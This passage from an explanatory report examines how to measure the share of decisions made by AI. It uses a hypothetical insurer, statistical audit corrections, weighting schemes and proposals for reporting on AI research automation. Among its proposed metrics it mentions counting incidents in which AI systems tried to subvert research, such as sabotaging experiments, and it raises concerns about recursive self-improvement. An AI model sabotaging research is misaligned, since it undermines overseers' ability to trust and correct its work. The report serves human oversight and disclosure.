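Suppose the AI labels 87.9% of the insurer's decisions automated, and an auditor checks 800 cases drawn at random from the whole log. In 40 of them, the AI's label was "automated" but a person had substantive input. In another 12, the AI's label was not "automated" but no person had substantive input. The AI's figure is therefore too high by 28 ÷ 800, or 3.5 points, and the corrected share is 84.4%. The standard error is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 if the auditor had used the same 800 cases without the AI's labels.

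The earlier audit used the log's labels to decide which files to check, and achieved a standard error of 0.7 points with the same amount of reading and no AI. AI labeling is worth paying for only if it is considerably more accurate than the labels the insurer already has. If the AI were wrong in 2% of cases, the standard error would fall to about 0.5 points.

Poor AI labels can make the corrected estimate less precise, but they don't bias it. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that the method isn't always more precise than using only the checked cases. For the insurer, it would be less precise if the AI were wrong more than about 13% of the time, with errors balanced in both directions. A later version of the method reduces this risk by giving the AI's labels less weight when they are less informative. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove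 in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the simple version has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

Song and colleagues also stress that the checked cases must be representative and must not have been used to train the AI. If the insurer used the same 800 cases to improve its AI's instructions and to measure the AI's errors, it would underestimate the errors in the rest of the log, and the confidence interval would be too narrow.

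An auditor may want to check more of the cases that look doubtful, which makes the sample unrepresentative. A related method, design-based supervised learning, corrects for this by weighting each checked case according to its chance of selection. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) explains that the method works however biased the AI's labels are, as long as the auditor knows every case's chance of selection and none is close to zero. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) found that this method often reduced bias more than prediction-powered inference did, but that its performance varied more across datasets.

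The auditor must also check some of the cases where the AI found nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that reported no defects in a batch of AI agents' conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't help here, because with no positive labels to adjust, it returns zero or less. Checking a random sample of the unflagged conversations could have revealed that the checker was missing defects. In the insurer's case, an AI might label every signed refusal "human" because it treats a signature as proof that a person made the decision, and the auditor would discover this only by checking a sample of signed refusals.

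## Combining the counts into one figure for an organization

The file audit put the insurer's automated share at 84.4%, or 844,000 of its million claim decisions. Suppose those claims averaged $200 each and the other 156,000, in which a person had substantive input, averaged $3,000. AI and other software would then have decided claims worth $168.8 million out of $636.8 million, or 26.5% of the money. The insurer also made 40 configuration decisions that year. Ten of them had no human review, so the automated share for that class was 25%.

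All three figures are defensible measures of how much the insurer has automated. Adding the 40 configuration decisions to the million claims doesn't produce a better one, because the pooled share is 84.4% whether people review all 40 changes or none. To get a single figure that reflects more than the number of claims, someone has to decide how much weight to give each decision.

AI companies face the same problem when they measure their own work. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's September 2026 report on its use of its own agents, says that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor. Agents therefore accounted for about 76% of the combined time. But high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems, so agents'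 share of those decisions could be close to zero.

People can easily mistake one measure for another. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes OpenAI's agents as producing more than three days of "research output" per human day, but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full day to the running time.

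### Six possible weights

| Weight | What it captures | Data it needs | How a company could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | How often software decides | A list of decisions and a fixed rule for what counts as one | Split or merge decisions to move the share |
| Money | Who controls the spending | The amount at stake in each case | Use amounts paid, so that full refusals count for nothing |
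| People affected | How many people a decision reaches | Customers and dependents in each case | Count only policyholders when software decides for whole families |
| Severity | How much harm a wrong decision could do | Ratings against written criteria | Rate automated decisions as minor |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo a mistake | Records of appeals and corrections, and how long they took | Call a refusal reversible because an appeal form exists |
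| Later cases governed | How far a rule or setting reaches | The versions in force for each case | Credit human-approved settings with cases they barely influenced |

After a simple count, weighting by money is easiest, since claims systems already record amounts. But it makes a $30,000 claim for a boat count as much as 100 claims for $300, even if some of the smaller claims matter more to the people who made them. The share by money can also change for reasons unrelated to automation. If a bad storm raised the average claim decided by staff from $3,000 to $4,000, the automated share by money would fall from 26.5% to 21.3%, even if the software and staff each decided as many claims as before.

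Counting the people affected gives equal weight to the boat owner and the small claimant, and more weight to a decision about a policy that covers 500 employees. It ignores how much the decision matters to each person, which a severity weight is meant to capture.

Severity ratings need numbers attached to them, and the choice of numbers can matter as much as the ratings. Suppose the insurer sorts its claims into three grades:

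| Severity | Decisions | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900,000 | 830,000 |
| Serious | 95,000 | 14,000 |
| Grave | 5,000 | 0 |

The automated share is 77.6% with weights of 1, 2 and 3, but 41.3% with weights of 1, 10 and 100. Both sets rank the grades in the same order, and nothing in the log shows which is right.

In its study of agent use, Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and routine checks of whether a system was running averaged 1.1. Anthropic regards the scores as comparative indicators, not precise measurements. They are decent evidence that retrieving the records is riskier than running the checks, but using them as weights would assume that it is exactly four times as risky.

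Anthropic also estimated that 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reversibility is a poor substitute for severity, because an irreversible email may be harmless, while an insurer can reverse a wrongly refused claim after the customer has gone two months without a car. A company that uses reversibility this way should record how long corrections take. A low reversal rate is also as ambiguous as a low override rate, because the decisions may have been right or they may have been hard to appeal.

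Weighting by later cases makes the most difference to configuration decisions. Suppose each of the 30 changes that people reviewed governed 20,000 claims on average, and each of the ten unreviewed changes governed 140,000. The unreviewed changes then account for 1.4 million of 2 million, or 70%, compared with 25% when each change counts once. The total exceeds the insurer's million claims because several settings can govern the same claim, so an analyst shouldn't add this count to the count of claims, whoever they think decided the later cases.

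### Splitting and merging decisions

An unweighted count depends on how work is divided into decisions. Suppose the insurer's staff start recording three decisions for each claim they examine: whether the policy covers it, how bad the damage is and how much to pay. Their 156,000 decisions become 468,000, and the automated share falls from 84.4% to 64.3%. If instead the software records three decisions per claim and staff record one, the share rises to 94.2%. If both record three, it stays at 84.4%.

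Small classes are even more sensitive to how decisions are counted. One of the ten unreviewed configuration decisions might be to let software adjust the fraud cutoff every night. If each night's adjustment counts as a decision, that one entry becomes 365, and the automated share of configuration decisions rises from 25% to 93%. Merging human decisions can also raise the share. If managers approved their 30 changes in four quarterly packages and the insurer counted each package as one decision, the share would be 10 out of 14, or 71%.

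Splitting a claim into several decisions doesn't change its total money weight, as long as the parts add up to the original amount. Three decisions about a $3,000 claim can count for $1,000 each, which leaves both sums in the automated-share formula unchanged. With severity scores, however, each of the three decisions might keep the whole claim's rating, which would triple the claim's weight. A company can avoid this by dividing each claim's weight among its decisions or by counting only final outcomes. It should choose one method before counting and apply it equally to people and software.

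Running time has a similar problem. If a researcher divides a task among four agents that each run for an hour, the total is four hours of agent time, even if one agent could have done the work in two hours.

### When the mix of work changes

An organization's automated share can rise while the share in every department falls. Suppose the insurer sells more phone insurance next year and less of everything else:

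| Department | Decisions this year | Automated | Decisions next year | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and windscreen claims | 800,000 | 760,000 (95%) | 900,000 | 846,000 (94%) |
| All other claims | 200,000 | 84,000 (42%) | 100,000 | 40,000 (40%) |
| Whole insurer | 1,000,000 | 844,000 (84.4%) | 1,000,000 | 886,000 (88.6%) |

Both departments leave slightly more of their decisions to people, but the insurer's automated share rises by 4.2 percentage points because 100,000 decisions have moved to the highly automated department. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

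An analyst can separate the two effects. Let v be a department's share of all decisions and r its automated rate, with 1 for this year and 2 for next year. Adding up over the departments,

change in automated share = Σ r₁(v₂ − v₁) + Σ v₂(r₂ − r₁)

The first sum, 9.5 − 4.2 = 5.3 points, is the effect of the changed mix. The second, −0.9 − 0.2 = −1.1 points, is the effect of changes within departments. A simpler alternative is to apply next year's rates to this year's mix, which gives 83.2%. This figure shows that managers didn't hand over more authority, but 88.6% is still the correct share of next year's claims that software will settle.

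An organization can create composition effects deliberately. If the insurer sent its disputed claims to an outside firm and stopped counting them, its automated share would rise immediately. Composition effects also occur between organizations, as when one large marketplace changes the combined automated share for all platforms in the EU's moderation database.

A changing mix of users can also hide a trend. Experienced users let Claude Code work more independently than new users do, but its median uninterrupted run stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. Anthropic says it would expect this stability in a product that is gaining many inexperienced users. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, while the user base was doubling, and Anthropic suggests the new users may be one reason.

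The same study found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If those were the only two kinds of task, and simple tasks grew from 30% to 50% of all calls, overall human involvement would rise from 73% to 77%, even though nobody was supervising either kind more closely.

### Reasons to distort the figure

A company can make itself look better supervised by adding approvals. Suppose the insurer makes employees click "approve" on 300,000 claims that its software already settles correctly without them. If every click counts as human input, the automated share falls from 84.4% to 54.4%. At four seconds a click, this would take one employee about 333 hours, or a little over eight 40-hour weeks. Under the stricter definition, which requires substantive input, the share stays at 84.4%, but an outsider would need review times or an audit to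 know that.

Chan and colleagues warn that AI companies could understate how much of their research is automated for fear of government intervention. Rules that require human approval could also lead more people to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every agent action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but the evidence that people approve requests carelessly supports its argument.

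A company may instead be tempted to overstate automation to investors. The allegations about Nate describe an extreme case, but a company can do this without lying. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, note that AI companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. The insurer could tell investors that software makes 84.4% of its decisions and tell its regulator that people decide 73.5% of the money, and both statements would be true.

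Publishing the same figures, with their numerators and denominators, to both audiences would make this harder. The company should also set its definitions before it sees the results, and recalculate the figures for earlier years whenever it changes a definition.

Outside checks on the figure also matter. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay on AI regulation, compares disclosure without verification to a law that makes companies publish financial statements in a world without auditors. Walmart could comply by reporting its income, but the public couldn't check the number. An automated share is harder to check than income because the auditor also has to judge whether people really examined the cases.

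### A single index or a profile

An index combines several measures into one number. The simplest for the insurer is the average of its three shares:

(84.4 + 26.5 + 25) ÷ 3 = 45.3

The index depends heavily on the weights. If the share of claims by number gets 60% of the weight and the other two get 20% each, the index is 60.9. If the share of configuration decisions gets 60% instead, it is 37.2. The index isn't a share of anything, so reporting it as "45.3% automated" would be misleading.

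There is still a good case for an index, because a board or regulator can follow one number over time, compare companies and set a threshold that triggers closer inspection. An index with published, fixed weights also limits cherry-picking. If a company reports ten separate figures, it can put the most flattering one in its press release, and most readers won't look at the rest.

The main problem is that a change in one part of an index can cancel out a more important change in another. Suppose unreviewed configuration decisions rise from 10 to 20 out of 40, which raises the automated share of those decisions from 25% to 50%. In the same year, the insurer adds token approvals to 250,000 small claims and counts them as human input, which lowers the automated share of claims to 59.4% by number and 18.7% by money. The equally weighted index falls from 45.3 to 42.7, even though software has more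 control over the insurer's rules and people have no more real control over its claims.

Chan and colleagues describe a related problem in AI research. A company could automate most of its research but still depend on people for one essential task, such as setting the direction. Automating that last task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures of automation. They recommend using several measures together, because none tracks automation perfectly and each can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, they would worry more if AI became more involved in high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work.

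A profile keeps the classes of decision apart. The insurer's might look like this, with invented figures for the details:

| Class of decision | Decisions | Automated | Made by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a claim | 900,000 | 92% | 24% |
| Refusing a claim | 100,000 | 16% | 6% |
| Changing a setting, rule or model | 40 | 25% | 5% |
| Reinsurance and acquisitions | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows add up to the same 844,000 automated claims, but they also show that people handle most refusals. If unreviewed configuration changes doubled, the third row would show it. The profile takes more work to produce, because the auditor needs a large enough sample of refusals as well as of payments. It also depends on how decisions are divided into classes, and a company could hide automated refusals by grouping them with payments.

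Average success rates hide similar differences. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. Giving the agents more training runs to check would raise the average even if the agents had not improved.

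A profile is the better default for measuring AI's share of decisions because it keeps detail that can't be recovered from an index. A regulator that needs one number can still calculate an index from the profile and publish the weights it used. Kulveit and colleagues also propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics, and don't combine them into a total.

### Proposals for company reporting

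The most detailed reporting proposals cover companies that develop AI. Governments and researchers want to know how far these companies have automated their own research, partly because such automation could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and suggest who should collect each one. They consider four of them promising for confidential reports to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry:

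- how AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a training run
- incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment
- how the company divides its computing power among training, experiments, internal agents and customers
- computing costs as a percentage of all spending on AI research and development

They expect the last of these to be easy to calculate from existing accounts, but it is an indirect measure, since the percentage could rise either because agents had replaced researchers or because chips had become more expensive. They also want companies to keep a list of what AI systems may do with each level of human approval. Such a list is a type of decision-rights register, so it wouldn't show how often AI decides.

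Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how often people review AI's work or intervene in it, how large and sophisticated the delegated tasks are, and the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. They also suggest comparing the computing power used for experiments that people designed with the computing power used for experiments that AI designed. That ratio is close to a share of decisions weighted by computing power instead of money.

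The workshop's participants disagreed about whether disclosure should be mandatory. Under one option, companies would give detailed, sensitive information to the government and a more general report to the public. Some participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. They concluded in January 2026 that the new transparency rules in the EU and California did little to reveal how far AI research had been automated.

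OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) calls for a US law that would require AI companies to report publicly on how they track progress toward recursive self-improvement. Companies would share measurements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and outside assessors would periodically evaluate them using the center's methods. The proposal leaves the center to develop the measures with companies and researchers. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI asks for these measures to be shared across the industry.

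A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the proposal's list of duties is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites, and cites the requirement for comparable transparency reports as an example. The objection is serious for any measure of decisions, because two companies' figures aren't comparable until both define "decision" and "human review" the same way. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about companies that categorize their tasks differently.

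OpenAI has started reporting voluntarily. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), has the same main title as its September one. It groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and these include the use of agents relative to labor costs, how researchers spend their time, and the number of experiments. The report describes research activity and has no category for decisions.

None of these proposals would give an outsider the total number of decisions a company makes, which is needed to calculate AI's share. Chan and colleagues' survey of high-stakes decisions comes closest. A company that attached the survey to every required sign-off could publish how many such decisions it made, how many involved AI, and how many had substantive human review. An insurer could do the same for its 40 configuration decisions, which are few enough that it could check every one instead of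 a sample.
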